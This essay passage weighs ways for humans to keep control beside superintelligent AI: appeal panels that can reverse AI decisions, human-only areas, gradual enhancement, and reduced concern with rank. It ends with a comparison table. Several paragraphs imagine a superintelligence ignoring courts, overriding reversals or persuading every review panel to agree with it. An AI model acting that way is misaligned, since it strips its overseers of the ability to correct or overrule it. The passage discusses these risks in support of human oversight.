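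Speed is a problem for any such system. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the wise talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree. Suppose the AI made a million decisions a day that affected people, and each appeal took a panel one day. A thousand panels could review only one decision in a thousand. That might be enough if most people were content, but the panels could not prevent damage that happened before anyone complained. It would therefore make sense to let reversible decisions, such as a new bus timetable, take effect at once and to delay irreversible ones, such as flooding a valley, until any appeal had been heard.

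People already need something similar for the companies that make AI. Chesterman recommends making AI systems traceable, imposing strict duties of oversight on the people responsible for them, and requiring those people to set money aside for possible harms. Amodei wants any American federal law to leave the states free to go further in most areas, and wants careless companies to remain liable even if they have followed the rules. Each of Amodei's proposals would give someone with a complaint more than one place to take it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees with both, though he criticises much else in Amodei's essay.

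None of this would be enough against a superintelligence that could ignore a court. Chesterman asks whether humanity will still "control the pen" when the law decides who counts as a person, and the same question applies to every other legal decision. Contestability works only if the AI's design prevents it from overriding the result, or if people can run things without it. That makes the arrangement expensive, because a country that wanted to be able to dismiss its AI would have to keep training doctors and engineers it rarely needed. People would also sometimes reverse good decisions, and the would-be pilot might crash as a result.

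People could test whether the system was working by reversing a decision that the AI recommended keeping, then checking a year later whether it had stayed reversed. They could do this regularly on minor matters. Counting reversals would be a worse test, because if the panels never overturned anything, the AI might be excellent or the panels might be too impressed to disagree with it.

### Caring less about rank

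If people cannot catch up with superior minds, perhaps they could mind less. *Amputation of Destiny* suggests this only for people created later.

A commenter on the essay develops the idea by proposing that people create, and live among, a large number of new people who care little about status. Almost everybody wants to be exceptional at something, but only a few members of any community can be. In a town of 1,000, for example, only 100 people can be in the top tenth. If 9,000 newcomers moved in who neither competed with the original residents nor wanted to, all 1,000 original residents could be in the top tenth of the enlarged town. The commenter also proposes that superintelligences run simulated adventures in which each person is the hero. The villains would be unconscious puppets, but the companions a person grew close to would become real people, designed to be glad of their origins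 when they learned about them.

The commenter admits that the plan would fail for anyone who wanted to compare themselves only with other original humans. Many people would, because it is not flattering for a chess champion to learn that his opponents were designed not to mind losing. The newcomers would have a stronger complaint, even if they never made it, because they would exist to make somebody else feel better, like the friends CelestAI supplies.

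Changing one's own feelings is less troubling. People already do this without technology when they outgrow a teenage wish to be famous, and Venkatesh's contentment at not being the best mathematician in the room seems healthy. It might be reasonable to take a drug that produced the same attitude. Another commenter, who wants to live in the Culture, tells anyone who would find life there meaningless, "then you modify yourself. Not me." That is a fair rule about who should change, and it means nobody, including an AI, should impose the change on others.

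The greatest danger is that the treatment would remove too much. A person would probably gain by no longer needing to be admired. But if she also stopped minding whether others decide where she lives, they would still be deciding, and they would have more power over her because she would no longer object.

This makes failure very hard to detect, because the people affected would say they were happy. One sign is whether they still object when a decision harms them. A woman who laughs at losing a race is in no danger if she still appeals against the demolition of her house, but something has gone wrong if she laughs at that too.

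### The six arrangements side by side

The table supposes that people add each arrangement, by itself, to the example future.

| Arrangement | Peerhood | Worth | Effort | Control of the future | Freedom from a master |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example future, unchanged | No | Kept | Meaning mostly kept, effect mostly lost | No | No |
| AI that is not a person | No | Kept, with fewer rival claims | As in the unchanged future | No | No |
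| Areas without superior minds | Among the people inside | Kept | Much of its effect restored inside | Inside only | Only if the AI cannot enter |
| Gradual enhancement | Only if nobody, including the AI, grows too fast | Kept | More effect for those who keep up | Possibly | Depends on who enforces the limit |
| Slower development | Same result, later | Kept | Same result, later | Only if people use the time to choose | Same result, later |
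| Decisions people can reverse | On some matters | Kept | As in the unchanged future | Largely | Yes, if reversals hold |
| Caring less about rank | No | Kept | Easier to enjoy, no more effect | No | No |

Freedom from a master gets a "No" even under an AI that is not a person, because a prisoner sentenced by an unconscious program, with no right of appeal, is no freer than one sentenced by a judge. Some readers will dispute this, perhaps because they feel that only a person can be a master and that living under an unconscious machine is more like living in a harsh climate. But if the program has no will of its own, the will behind it may be that of the few engineers who chose its goal. People would then be living under something like a constitution that nobody can amend, and the engineers who wrote it might have been dead for centuries.

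Gradual enhancement's entry in the same column is uncertain because a speed limit needs someone to enforce it. Anyone who secretly broke the limit for ten years would be 512 times as able as those who obeyed it, so the enforcer would have to catch them early or be even more able. Yudkowsky's solutions rely on a "singleton", an authority with no rivals. If that authority were a superintelligence with the final say, people would be equal to one another but all subject to its rule. They might avoid this by increasing their abilities together and watching each other closely, but they would have to start before anyone was far ahead.

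The hardest entry to judge is control of the future when people can reverse the AI's decisions. People would need the power to reverse its refusals as well as veto its plans, because with only a veto they could never carry out their own plans. If a nation voted to settle Mars and the AI refused, for example, the nation could overrule it and go. With both powers, people would be in control even in years when they took all of the AI's advice. But a superintelligence might be able to persuade any panel to agree with it. People would then never use their right to overrule it, and they would find it very hard to tell whether that was because it was always right or always persuasive.
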